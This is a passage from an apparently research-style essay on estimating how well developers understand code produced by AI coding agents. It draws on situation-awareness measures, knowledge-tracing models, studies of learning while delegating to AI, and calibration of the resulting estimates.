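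*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. SAGAT detected a difference that researchers expected, such as one between two display designs, in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM detected an expected difference in 64% of studies. Self-ratings mostly did not correlate significantly with either method and seem to reflect people's confidence and workload.

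The evidence on disruption is less settled. SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of the 11 that checked. But Moens and colleagues cite reviews that found SAGAT intrusive and one construction study that found SPAM less intrusive. The figures most favourable to SAGAT match those in Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021). Endsley devised SAGAT, so agreement from independent reviewers would carry more weight. Her analysis also found the two methods equally good at predicting performance.

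Knowledge tracing has to estimate what one person understands, and a method that reliably detects differences between groups may still be too imprecise for that. In a study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT, or how closely scores on its questions were correlated, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.70.

SAGAT has rarely suited real work because it requires freezing the task, which is impossible with an aircraft in flight. Software can easily pause a coding agent between steps, so it could ask the user what the agent is about to do before letting it continue. But it can't pause customers' payments or safely pause a half-finished migration. Keeping the displays visible, as in SPAM, may also be fairer to a developer who doesn't remember which command is running but can find out in three seconds.

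### When people act on something and can't report it later

A person can give a wrong answer about something they knew earlier. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people monitor four drones through 20 scenes of about 17 seconds each. Participants watched 24 changing readings and clicked any that became critical. Half the participants had a voice assistant that announced each problem in full. For the others, the assistant left out what it predicted the person already knew and used the time to mention more problems. After each scene, participants marked which of the 24 readings they believed had become critical.

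Participants with the selective assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for the others. Yet their answers after the scenes were not reliably more accurate (p = 0.55). Das and colleagues note that clicks and answers "often disagree", even though both are meant to reflect the same awareness. People may have noticed a problem, dealt with it and forgotten it, or they may have responded to the alerts without understanding the whole scene. The experiment can't separate these explanations. One participant reported a mental load so high that they were "not committing things to memory".

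The questions came only at the end of each scene, which Moens and colleagues list among the departures from SAGAT's intended use that affect its sensitivity. Software that measures whether a developer is aware of the migration should therefore ask while the migration is running. Delay does less harm when measuring product understanding. A developer who knew how timeouts worked at two o'clock but can't explain them at four may be unable to help when a customer complains, so the later answer is the relevant one.

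### Choosing what to ask

With time for only a few questions, the software should prefer those whose answers it can't already predict. *Expected information gain* measures this as the average reduction in uncertainty that an answer would bring. If p is the estimate that the developer understands a component, the uncertainty in bits is:

Uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 1 bit when p is 0.50 and 0.29 bits when p is 0.95. For the four-option question at 0.50, the chance of a right answer is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.575. A right answer moves the estimate to 0.78 and leaves 0.76 bits of uncertainty, while a wrong one moves it to 0.12 and leaves 0.52 bits. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.66 bits, so the expected gain is 0.34 bits. The table shows the same calculation for a component at 0.95 and for questions that are easier or harder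 to guess, with the slip rate held at 0.10.

| Estimate before | Guess rate | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | Expected gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The same question is more than four times as informative when the estimated probability that the user knows a component is 0.50 as when it is 0.95. The choice of question matters even more. Asking is nearly pointless if a user who doesn't know the component has a 0.80 chance of guessing correctly. A single request for an exact prediction, with no options to choose from, can be almost enough to establish whether the user knows it.

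Information gain doesn't account for the harm a misunderstanding would cause, so uncertainty about the wording of a log message counts as much as uncertainty about double charges. The software could multiply each gain by that harm, or ask only when the answer might change what it does next. Suppose it offers an explanation whenever an estimate is below 0.60. If the estimate is 0.95, a wrong answer would lower it only to 0.72, so the software would do nothing differently and shouldn't ask. For a riskier component, it might set the threshold at 0.80, and the same question would be worth asking because a wrong answer would lead to an explanation.

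### Interruption and annoyance

Every question also takes time and attention. *Counting the Wait* (2026) summarises decades of research in which interruptions slowed people down, led to more errors and increased workload, especially when badly timed. Software developers need time afterwards to rebuild their understanding of the task, a delay that *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) calls "resumption lag". *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. At ten minutes each, six questions would take up an hour of a four-hour session. Questions may be less disruptive to someone waiting for an agent than to someone in the middle of writing a function.

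Good timing can make questions less disruptive. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed developers for five days while an assistant intervened 229 times unprompted. They welcomed interventions most at natural boundaries, such as when they were saving finished work to the project's history. When the assistant spoke up after they had declined one of its edits, they dismissed it 62% of the time and engaged 31% of the time. This is a problem for knowledge tracing, because a rejection is ambiguous and asking the reason for it would be most useful then. Approval requests are a more promising time to ask, since the developer has already stopped to look at a change.

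Letting developers postpone questions, as SPAM does, would reduce the disruption further but bias the results. Developers would tend to answer when they were least busy, so the estimates would miss the periods when they were struggling to keep up.

People may also dislike being tested, even when the timing is good. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing people to think made them rely less on an AI system when it was wrong, but people preferred less demanding systems with which they performed worse. But practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* suggest having language models quiz them, and one proposes a quarterly audit that tests whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file. A quarterly audit is easier to accept than a quiz in the middle of a task, though, and it would come too late to stop a bad change.

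### Getting the answer from the agent

A developer who doesn't know the answer can ask the agent that wrote the code. If half of the developers who don't understand the timeout handling get the right answer this way, the guess rate rises from 0.25 to 0.625. The likelihood ratio of a right answer then falls from 3.6 to 1.44, so a right answer raises the estimate from 0.50 to only 0.59.

Indirect evidence suggests that users would have the AI answer such questions for them. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described giving bugs to the AI to analyse and fix because people couldn't understand the code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) did not let participants use the AI tool during a quiz about a piece of code. They could still see the code, but had only two to three minutes to answer four questions, so that they wouldn't put off reading it until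 the quiz.

An agent's software could pause the chat while the developer answers a question, or it could treat a request for help as a tutoring system treats a hint request and not count the answer that follows. It couldn't detect a developer consulting another AI system on a second screen. Developers have less reason to do that if nobody else sees their answers and they aren't penalized for answering "I don't know."

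### Questions that teach

Expecting a test changes how people work. Oertel and colleagues hid the comprehension task from participants so that they wouldn't study the code unusually hard. They cite three experiments, each with 172 people, in which handing mental work to an outside aid improved immediate performance but worsened results on a surprise memory test. When participants knew the test was coming, the harm almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the aid.

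Answering questions can also help users learn. Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024), in *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, point out that questions about code require people to read and trace it, which is known to help students learn. In the Jask trial, most students reported learning or reinforcing terminology, and about a third reported the same for loops, recursion and the values of variables, but these gains were self-reported and not tested. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a project course in which instructors told some students that they understood too little of their AI-generated code. According to the report, it is highly likely that those students worked to understand the code the following week, but there was no comparison group.

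An estimate can therefore be out of date as soon as the developer has answered. BKT's learning step can account for this change. Suppose a wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.12 and the software then shows an explanation. If 60% of developers who didn't already understand the behaviour do so after reading it, the estimate should rise to about 0.65. But asking the same question again would mostly test whether the developer remembered the answer, so the software would need a new question about the same behaviour.

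Much of this change is welcome. A researcher studying how well people understand code under ordinary conditions has to avoid it, but here the questions are meant to prevent double charges. A developer who reads the retry code because a question might be coming is more likely to notice that the agent generates a new key each time. But people prepare for the questions they expect, so a developer who has learned that the software always asks about timeouts may read that code closely and skip the nightly job that deletes the keys.

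## How understanding changes while the agent keeps working

BKT assumes that the student does the practising and that the subject stays the same. In the billing session, the agent does most of the practising and keeps changing what there is to know. The third premise, that a model can describe how understanding changes, therefore holds only if the model includes a learning rate for people who delegate and a way to represent knowledge going out of date.

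### What people learn when an AI system does the work

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

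The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. Everyone with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so the group that completed more work learned less from the work.

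The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a developer needs to catch an agent's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin suspect this is because participants without AI ran into more errors, with a median of three compared with one for participants with AI. Many errors were typos, but some arose from misunderstanding how Trio starts an operation and waits for it, and participants had to work out what was wrong to get past those. Five participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues similarly said that their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for the planted errors.

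Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of working | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
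| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so curious programmers may both ask more and learn more. Still, the two top scorers produced their code in nearly the same way as the four who delegated everything, and the visible difference was that the top scorers asked questions afterwards. Quiz scores were not notably different between people who retyped the AI's code and people who pasted it, and the group that spent longest on the tasks scored lowest, so handling the code or spending time on it does not seem to be enough for learning.

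Trio is a general skill, so this experiment is better evidence about learning to make payment retries safe than about learning what one billing service does. Oertel and colleagues came closer to measuring how well people understand a particular product. Their participants found 88.5% of the planted errors in code they had written, 80% in code they had produced with a chatbot and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Working with the chatbot therefore gave them about 60% of the advantage that writing the code gave them. The comparison is rough, because the unseen code contained five errors instead of four, but it is clear that people who delegate learn something. Agent users may learn less than these figures suggest, because a chatbot user still has to write requests and fit the replies into the program. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more for that reason.

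### A learning rate for someone who delegates

The quiz scores can give a rough idea of BKT's learning parameter, T. Suppose that nobody knew Trio's concepts at the start, that each concept came up four times during the tasks, and that the quiz had a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1 (all invented). People without AI scored 67%, which implies a 0.67 chance of knowing a given concept by the end and a learning rate of 0.24. Those who delegated everything scored 39%, which implies a 0.27 chance and a learning rate of 0.08. For the two people who asked about the code afterwards, the learning rate would be 0.51.

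The range among people using the same assistant is so wide that a single value of T for "AI users" would be wrong for most of them. T has to depend on what the developer does when a component comes up. It should be near zero when the developer clicks "Accept all" on the agent's code change, and much higher when the developer questions the change.

A variant of BKT already separates learning from answering. Baker, Gowda and Salamin (2018), in *Modeling the Learning That Takes Place Between Online Assessments*, studied a school platform where students watch a video or read a text, complete a set of problems and get feedback only at the end of the set. Their model, BKT-PL (for "periodic learning"), still updates its estimate after every answer but applies the learning step only once per set, when the student moves on to more teaching material. On data from 298 students, it predicted answers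 slightly better than standard BKT, with an AUC of 0.699 compared with 0.677. Some of that gain may come from the separate guess and slip rates that BKT-PL also gave each problem.

BKT-PL also estimates a learning rate for each piece of material, which measures how well it teaches. The rates averaged 0.18 and ranged from 0.001 to 0.989. One piece on dividing fractions by fractions had a rate of 0.43, and another had a rate of 0.001. Students saw the material in a fixed order, so a low rate may only mean that the students still struggling when they reached that piece were missing some earlier knowledge.

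Agent software could do the same by applying the learning step when the developer reads a change, asks about it or receives an explanation, and skipping it when the agent only works on the code. Fitting the rates would be harder, because each of the materials that Baker and colleagues singled out as effective had at least 150 cases, whereas an agent's summary of its latest change has one reader. The software would have to pool similar events from many sessions, such as all one-line summaries, even though some summaries teach far more than others.

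### When the agent makes old knowledge false

Suppose the billing service keeps each payment's key in the order record, and the developer knows this prevents a restart from causing a double charge. In the third hour, the agent moves the keys to a temporary store that empties whenever the service restarts. The developer hasn't forgotten anything, but their belief that a restart can't cause a double charge is now false.

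A modified learning step can represent this. It is an illustration with invented values, not a published model. Let p be the estimate just before the change, c the probability that the change makes the developer's knowledge of the component false, and r the probability that someone who doesn't know the new behaviour learns it by reading about the change:

New estimate = p(1 − c) + [1 − p(1 − c)]r

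The first term is the chance that the developer knew the component and that their knowledge is still true. The bracket is the chance of every other case, and reading brings the developer up to date in a share r of those cases. With p = 0.9, c = 0.6 and r = 0.2, the first term is 0.36 and the second is 0.64 × 0.2, or about 0.13, so the estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.49. The table shows what happens if the agent makes more changes of the same kind.

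| Chance that reading restores knowledge (r) | After one change | After two | After three | Settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The developer's initial understanding soon has little effect on the estimate. With r at 0.2, a developer who began at 0.10 would be at 0.29 after three changes, almost the same as the one who began at 0.90. From then on the estimate depends mostly on how often the agent changes the behaviour and how well the developer keeps up.

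Software can often check whether a change has made old knowledge false. If the component is a behaviour, such as how many times the service charges a customer after a restart, it can run the same simulation before and after the change. If the result is the same, c is close to 0, even if the agent has reorganised hundreds of lines of code. If the result differs, c is close to 1 for anyone who knew the old answer. Components that no test covers, such as the reasons for a design, get intermediate values.

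The value of r is harder to establish, but there is some reason to expect it to be low. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they were with a file they had worked on and how closely they followed other people's changes to their files. Many said they followed these changes closely, but how closely they did so had no correlation with their familiarity (0.04). Familiarity did rise with the number of days on which they had edited the file themselves (0.67). Krüger and colleagues suggest that some developers may only read the notifications. All these answers are self-ratings, so they can't establish how much people learn from reading about a change, but they are a reason not to assume that a developer who has received a summary is up to date.

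Older measures of who knows which code already allow for changes by other people. *Degree-of-Knowledge* (Fritz, Ou and Murphy, 2009) describes a score that rises when a developer creates, edits or looks at a piece of code and falls when a colleague changes it. At one company, developers received 86 changes from colleagues for each one they made. But such scores count a colleague's changes regardless of their content, so renaming a variable lowers the developer's score as much as moving the keys. The scores also fall slowly. In a survey for *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), which estimates how many developers a project could lose before it stalled, six developers complained that a related score left too much credit with a file's first author.

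Agents create a worse problem for these scores, which *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues no longer track understanding. If the version history lists the developer as the author of the agent's rewrite, their score goes up just as the rewrite makes their knowledge of the code out of date.

The modified step also has a weakness, because it treats a developer with outdated knowledge like one who never knew, though the two will answer differently. Asked what happens to a retry after a restart, someone who never knew may pick any option, while someone with outdated knowledge will confidently pick the old behaviour. Software could therefore keep three probabilities instead of two. After one change in the example with r at 0.2, these are 0.49 for current knowledge, 0.43 for outdated knowledge and 0.08 for never having known. Suppose the software now asks a question with four options, one of which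 is the old behaviour, and that developers with current or outdated knowledge pick the answer they believe nine times out of ten while the others guess.

| Developer's answer | Knows the current behaviour | Knows only the old behaviour | Never knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current behaviour | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| The old behaviour | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Either of the other two | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

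Standard BKT would score the old behaviour as wrong, just like the other two options. But a developer who gives the old answer probably needs only one sentence about what changed, while one who never knew the behaviour needs the whole explanation.

### Forgetting and lapses of attention

A developer who answers a question correctly at two o'clock and incorrectly at four may have outdated knowledge, have forgotten the answer, or have been distracted, and each of these calls for a different response.

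| Cause | What the software can check | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the behaviour | Whether the simulation gives a new result | Show the old and new behaviour side by side |
| The developer forgot | Whether the code is unchanged and they last worked with it long ago | Give a short reminder |
| The developer was distracted | Whether they get a similar question right soon afterwards | Ask again at a quieter moment |

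Forgetting is probably the least important of these within one session. Krüger and colleagues fitted Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve to their data. In this curve, the share of knowledge remaining after t days is e^(−t/s), where s is the strength of the memory. For the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day, the median strength was 65 days. At that rate, people lose half their familiarity in about 45 days and 0.3% of it in four hours. One change with c at 0.6 reduces familiarity as much as 60 days of forgetting.

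That comparison probably overestimates how much agent users remember. The data are in whole days, so they can't show what people forget in the first few hours, and the developers were rating files they had contributed code to. People may have a weaker memory of code that an AI system wrote, even at the start. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those in the chatbot's code.

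Some newer tracers deal with gaps between study sessions. *HiTSKT* (2022) groups a student's answers by session and gives more weight to recent sessions. *FlatFormer* (Xia and Li, 2025) does something similar with a simpler network by labelling each answer with its session and building in memory decay. *Rethinking and Improving Student Learning and Forgetting Processes* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates an old answer's relevance to the next question from how much the student may have forgotten since. These methods would suit a developer who returns on Monday to code that nobody touched over the weekend. But they learn from school records, where the material never changes. In an agentic session, an answer about the keys should lose its weight as soon as the agent moves them, even if the user gave it only a minute ago. An answer about code the agent hasn't touched should stay useful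 all afternoon.

A model with a single forgetting rate overestimates what the developer understands about components the agent has changed and underestimates it for the rest. Suppose the developer is at 0.90 on ten components, the agent changes one of them with c at 0.6, and the developer reads nothing about the change. The estimate should fall to 0.36 for that component and stay at 0.90 for the other nine. A model that applies the average loss of 6% to every component puts all ten at 0.85. If the software explains any component below 0.60, it now explains nothing, although the developer is probably wrong about where the keys are. After seven such rounds without new answers, all ten estimates are below 0.60, and the software starts explaining code that the agent may never have touched.

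More answers alone would not fix this. The modified step is algebraically the same as BKT's learning step with forgetting, where the learning rate is r and the forgetting rate is c(1 − r), or 0.48 in the example. But the modified step applies only when the agent changes the component, so the software has to use its record of the agent's changes as well as the developer's answers.

The model should account for distraction by raising the slip rate. On a four-option question with a slip rate of 0.1, a wrong answer lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.55, which would trigger an explanation. If the developer is on a phone call and the slip rate is actually 0.4, the estimate should fall only to 0.83. Because BKT treats slips as independent, it would count two wrong answers during the same call as strong evidence of ignorance, and the software would interrupt a busy developer to explain something they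 already know.

### Catching up after a long run

A developer who leaves the agent working over lunch may return to dozens of changes. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly people can find out what an agent has done. Eight participants each examined the records of two finished runs, in which an agent had trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for answering medical questions. For one run they used AgentGUI, which sorts the agent's steps into a visual timeline, and for the other they used an existing viewer. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as where the time went, what files the agent produced and what had gone wrong.

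Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the other viewer. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the other viewer, though one score of 50% lowered the latter's average. Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

The study measured how well people could look things up. Participants had the record open and guidance on where to find the relevant information. Nobody tested what they remembered after closing the record, so the study can't be used to estimate r. It does suggest how long catching up takes, since 15 questions about a single run would take about 23 minutes with AgentGUI and 36 with the other viewer. A developer who had watched the start of the run might be faster, or might rely on what was true earlier without checking the record.

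Most of what an agent does in an hour doesn't make the developer's existing knowledge out of date, so a catch-up screen could be much shorter than the full record. Suppose the software is tracking 30 behaviours of the billing service and reruns its simulations when the developer returns. If three results have changed, and the developer probably knew the old results for two of them, the screen should show those two first. The developer has no reason to ask about either, because they think they already know the answer.

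## Fitting the estimate and checking that it is right

Most of the guess rates, slip rates and likelihood ratios in the billing example are invented. Premise 4 is that researchers could fit real values to data and check the estimates against an independent test. Tutoring systems have had such data and tests for decades, so their record suggests how accurate an estimate of a developer's understanding might be under good conditions.

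### How well tutors measure knowledge

In the 1990s, Corbett and Anderson tested their model on 25 students learning Lisp. The students worked through five sections of the course and kept practising until the tutor's estimate for every rule reached the mastery threshold. This took 38 required problems and an average of 29 extra ones. They also sat three tests without the tutor's help, with the results that Corbett and colleagues report:

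| Test | Predicted average score | Actual average score | Correlation across students |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The model always overestimated the class averages, by 5 to 8 percentage points. It predicted the differences between students less well. Its predictions explained about 6% of the variance in scores on the first test, 13% on the second and 44% on the third (calculated by squaring the correlations). The first test was easy, so there was little variation to predict.

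Acting on the estimates still seems to have helped. Of these students, 56% reached 90% correct, compared with 24% of a second group who did only the required problems. Some of that gain may have come simply from doing more problems.

The group thought the overestimate probably arose because some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For example, a student could choose whichever Lisp operator the skill meter hadn't yet ticked off. The overestimate was larger for students with weaker factual knowledge of Lisp (r = −0.63), who were more likely to need such tricks. Lost motivation didn't fit the data, because the students who fell short of their predictions spent longer on the test than the others. Forgetting didn't fit either, because the size of the error was unrelated to how long ago students had studied the material.

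A later experiment supports this explanation. The same researchers added feedback about the underlying facts to one version of the tutor. Students needed about 39 problems to reach mastery with the new version and 40 with the old one, but on a later test outside the tutor they averaged 0.96 with the new version and 0.86 with the old one. The difference was clear only on the outside test.

A developer can also learn rules that work only during the session. After two hours they may have found that telling the agent to "make the tests pass" usually works, that nobody objects if they approve a change with passing tests, and that "the key prevents it" is a good answer to any question about duplicate charges. These habits get changes through and produce the sensible instructions and correct answers that a tracing model counts as evidence of understanding. But they won't help the developer find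 the cause of a double charge when the agent is unavailable. If researchers fitted and checked the model only on what happened next in the session, such as whether the next change passed its tests, this developer's high estimates would appear correct.

### Predicting answers and measuring knowledge

A model that predicts answers well inside a tutor may not be the best measure of what students know outside it. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* compared several models using data from 598 sixth-graders who practised decimals and then took a 43-question test. For DKT, the researchers used each student's average prediction on a skill. For BKT, they tried both its final estimate and the same kind of average. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with the test scores.

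| Estimate | Ordering decimals | Number line | Sequences | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, final estimate | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| BKT, averaged predictions | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| DKT, averaged predictions | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

DKT did better than BKT's final estimate on three of the four skills, but part of its advantage came from averaging. On ordering decimals, averaging BKT's predictions reduced the gap from 0.27 to 0.06. Averaging may help because final estimates drift towards 0 or 1 after enough practice, while an average still reflects how much trouble the student had along the way. This can't be the whole explanation, because averaging helped BKT most on ordering decimals, where the final estimates didn't drift to the extremes. Averaging would be risky in an agentic session, because the average would still include answers the developer gave before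 the agent moved the keys.

In *How Well do Contemporary Knowledge Tracing Algorithms Predict the Knowledge Carried out...*, Baker, Scruggs and colleagues compared ten methods on 500 students who had learned decimals from a game, and DKT no longer led. The simplest method, the share of first attempts a student got right, correlated better with the later test than BKT's final estimates did on all five skills, though by only 0.01 on two of them, and better than DKT's on four. The strongest method overall was a form of logistic regression that accounted for each question's difficulty and gave more weight to recent answers. The researchers couldn't find a suitable significance test, so the small differences may be chance. They recommend evaluating predictions of performance and estimates of knowledge separately.

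A model can predict answers well without estimating knowledge well, because many things besides knowledge help to predict an answer. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model made of decision trees on 2.6 million answers from ASSISTments. Removing its two measures of how hard the skill and the question were for other students lowered its AUC by 0.056, while removing all four measures of the student's own past accuracy and practice lowered it by only 0.044. A tracer for agent users could similarly reach a good AUC by learning that almost everyone gets questions about button colours right and few people get questions about timeouts right, without learning which developers understand timeouts.

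### What agent sessions lack

Tutoring data has three features that records of agent sessions lack. First, many people answer the same questions. *Cold Start Problem* (Bhattacharjee and Wayllace, 2025) describes a standard ASSISTments dataset with 942,816 answers from 1,709 students to 3,162 questions on 102 components. That is about 9,200 answers per component, enough to separate guessing from knowledge. In agent sessions, only one developer may face a question about how a particular billing service handles a restart.

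The second is repetition. Students in that dataset averaged about 550 answers each, or five per component. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, has about 13 user messages per session. If the billing service has 30 components, that is less than one message for every two components, and many messages are bare instructions.

The third is a final test. Schools give tests anyway, but a session with an agent ends when the task is done, and nobody tests what the developer understood.

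Standard evaluations of tracing models also tend to exclude the short records that agent software would have to work with. In *Knowledge Tracing Models in Educational Data Mining*, Adhikary, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) dropped students with fewer than five answers and tested their models on the last fifth of each remaining student's record. Padi and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 20 answers. Zhang and MacLellan point out that comparatively few studies test how well these models work in live use with only a few answers.

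### Starting with little data

The *cold-start problem* is the difficulty of making predictions without earlier records. Bhattacharjee and Wayllace measured it by training models on past students and testing them on groups of ten new ones. On two datasets, DKT's accuracy began at 45% to 60% and reached about 75% by the twentieth question. An agent could rarely ask 20 questions in a session, let alone 20 about one component.

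One remedy is to train a network that can adapt to a new student with a small adjustment after a few answers. Bhattacharjee and Wayllace (2026), in *MAML-KT*, tried this on five groups of ten new students from one ASSISTments dataset. Accuracy on the third to tenth questions averaged 71.5%, compared with 66.9% for the best ordinary model in each group. But on another dataset the method briefly fell behind a rival around the eighth question, when many students were meeting new skills. The same problem could arise in the billing service, where every component is new.

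Sharing parameters across similar components is a better fit. Software could treat questions about retries in all projects as one kind and start each new question with the guess and slip rates typical of that kind. As answers came in, it would gradually give more weight to the question's own record. Yan, Tang and Shimada (2026), in *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing*, use a formula of this type to correct a model's predictions for individual questions. When about half the answers are right, their settings imply:

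Share of a question's apparent deviation to keep = n / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of answers to the question, and the deviation is measured in log odds. With 48 answers, the software would keep 92% of the difference between this question and a typical one, but with three answers only 43%. On a dataset where the median question had about three answers, this smoothing raised the average AUC from 0.678 to 0.707. Unsmoothed averages for each question and period lowered it to 0.665.

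With a single answer, the formula keeps only 20%, so a question that experts can guess without reading the code would look almost as informative as any other question about retries. Sharing also depends on how well the language model that writes the list of components sorts questions into kinds.

A background quiz can supply a starting estimate for each person. In an encouraging result from the Lisp tutor, Corbett and colleagues used students' factual knowledge to estimate how likely they were to learn rules that would carry over to the test. With this change, the correlation for the third test rose from 0.57 to 0.81 in a group of 16 students, and the overestimate on that test disappeared. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, a background quiz and the type of AI system together explained 40% of the variation in comprehension.

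The starting estimate matters most when there are few answers. Suppose a developer with a high quiz score starts at 0.60 and one with a low score starts at 0.30. After each gives one right answer with a likelihood ratio of 3.6, the estimates rise to 0.84 and 0.61. If the first developer is an expert who hasn't read the new code, using the quiz score made the estimate worse.

Text can help too. *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes* (2025) reports that signs of proficiency in students' written working generally improved predictions based on their first five answers. A developer's explanations could be used in the same way. *LLM-driven Effective Knowledge Tracing by Integrating Dual-channel Difficulty* (2025) reports that, with 10% or 20% of the usual records, its model did about 2% better than comparable models.

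### Separation and calibration

A model can rank developers correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. AUC measures only *separation*, which is how reliably people who understand receive higher estimates than people who don't. *Calibration* is how closely the estimates match the outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, people with an estimate of 0.70 understand 70% of the time.

Suppose 100 developers have worked on the timeout handling, and the software can sort them into two groups of 50. In the stronger group, 35 developers understand it, compared with 15 in the weaker group. The software explains the code to anyone with an estimate below 0.60. The table compares four versions of the software.

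| Version | Estimate, stronger group | Estimate, weaker group | AUC | Average calibration error | Need an explanation, don't get one | Get one without needing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Too high | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 50 | 0 |
| Too low | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 50 |
| Same for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

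The first three versions have the same AUC because they put the developers in the same order. Yan and colleagues give the general rule that rescaling the estimates without changing their order leaves AUC unchanged. But with the second version the software never explains anything, and with the third it interrupts everyone. The last version is perfectly calibrated but useless, so the software needs estimates that are calibrated and also rank developers correctly.

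Whether to interrupt depends on the probability itself. An explanation is worth giving when the chance that the developer doesn't understand, multiplied by the harm from a misunderstanding, is greater than the harm from interrupting. If an interruption takes four minutes and a misunderstanding wastes ten on average, the software should explain when the probability that the developer understands is below 0.60. Ranking the estimates would be enough only if the software gave a fixed number of explanations, such as three per session, and all misunderstandings were equally harmful.

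The standard method for computing the calibration errors in the table is to group similar estimates, compare each group's average estimate with its share of positive outcomes, and average the differences. Padi and colleagues found errors from 0.0006 to 0.0236 on their larger dataset. These are small, but the models trained on millions of answers, and the test students came from the same population as the training students. The best-calibrated model had an AUC of only 0.697, while the model with the highest AUC, 0.777, had a calibration error of 0.0023.

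In the game study by Baker and colleagues, a method based on counts of past successes and failures failed more seriously. It had one of the highest correlations with test scores on addition, at 0.50, but it also had the largest typical error, 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, because nearly all its estimates were above 0.99 or below 0.01.

Researchers can repair poor calibration by rescaling the estimates, but this requires outcomes from the new setting. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) describes this procedure for models that move from one course to another. Researchers need enough outcomes to measure calibration precisely. If 80% of developers with an estimate of 0.80 do understand, a sample of 25 test answers would typically give a figure between 64% and 96%. With 100 answers, the range narrows to 72% to 88%. Several answers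 from one person provide less information than the same number of answers from different people.

An average can also hide errors that affect particular users. The Lisp tutor's estimates were only 5 to 8 points too high overall, but they were further off for students with weak factual knowledge. Agent software would have to check calibration separately for novices, for experts and for each kind of component.

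### A study that would settle the matter

A decisive study would record developers working with an agent for several hours and then test their understanding without the agent's help. Ordinary sessions lack shared test questions, so all participants would start from the same code and written requirements for a billing service. Their agents would build different services, but researchers could still ask everyone the same questions, such as how many requests the service sends if the provider doesn't reply. The correct answer might be three for one participant and one for another, and researchers could find it by running each service.

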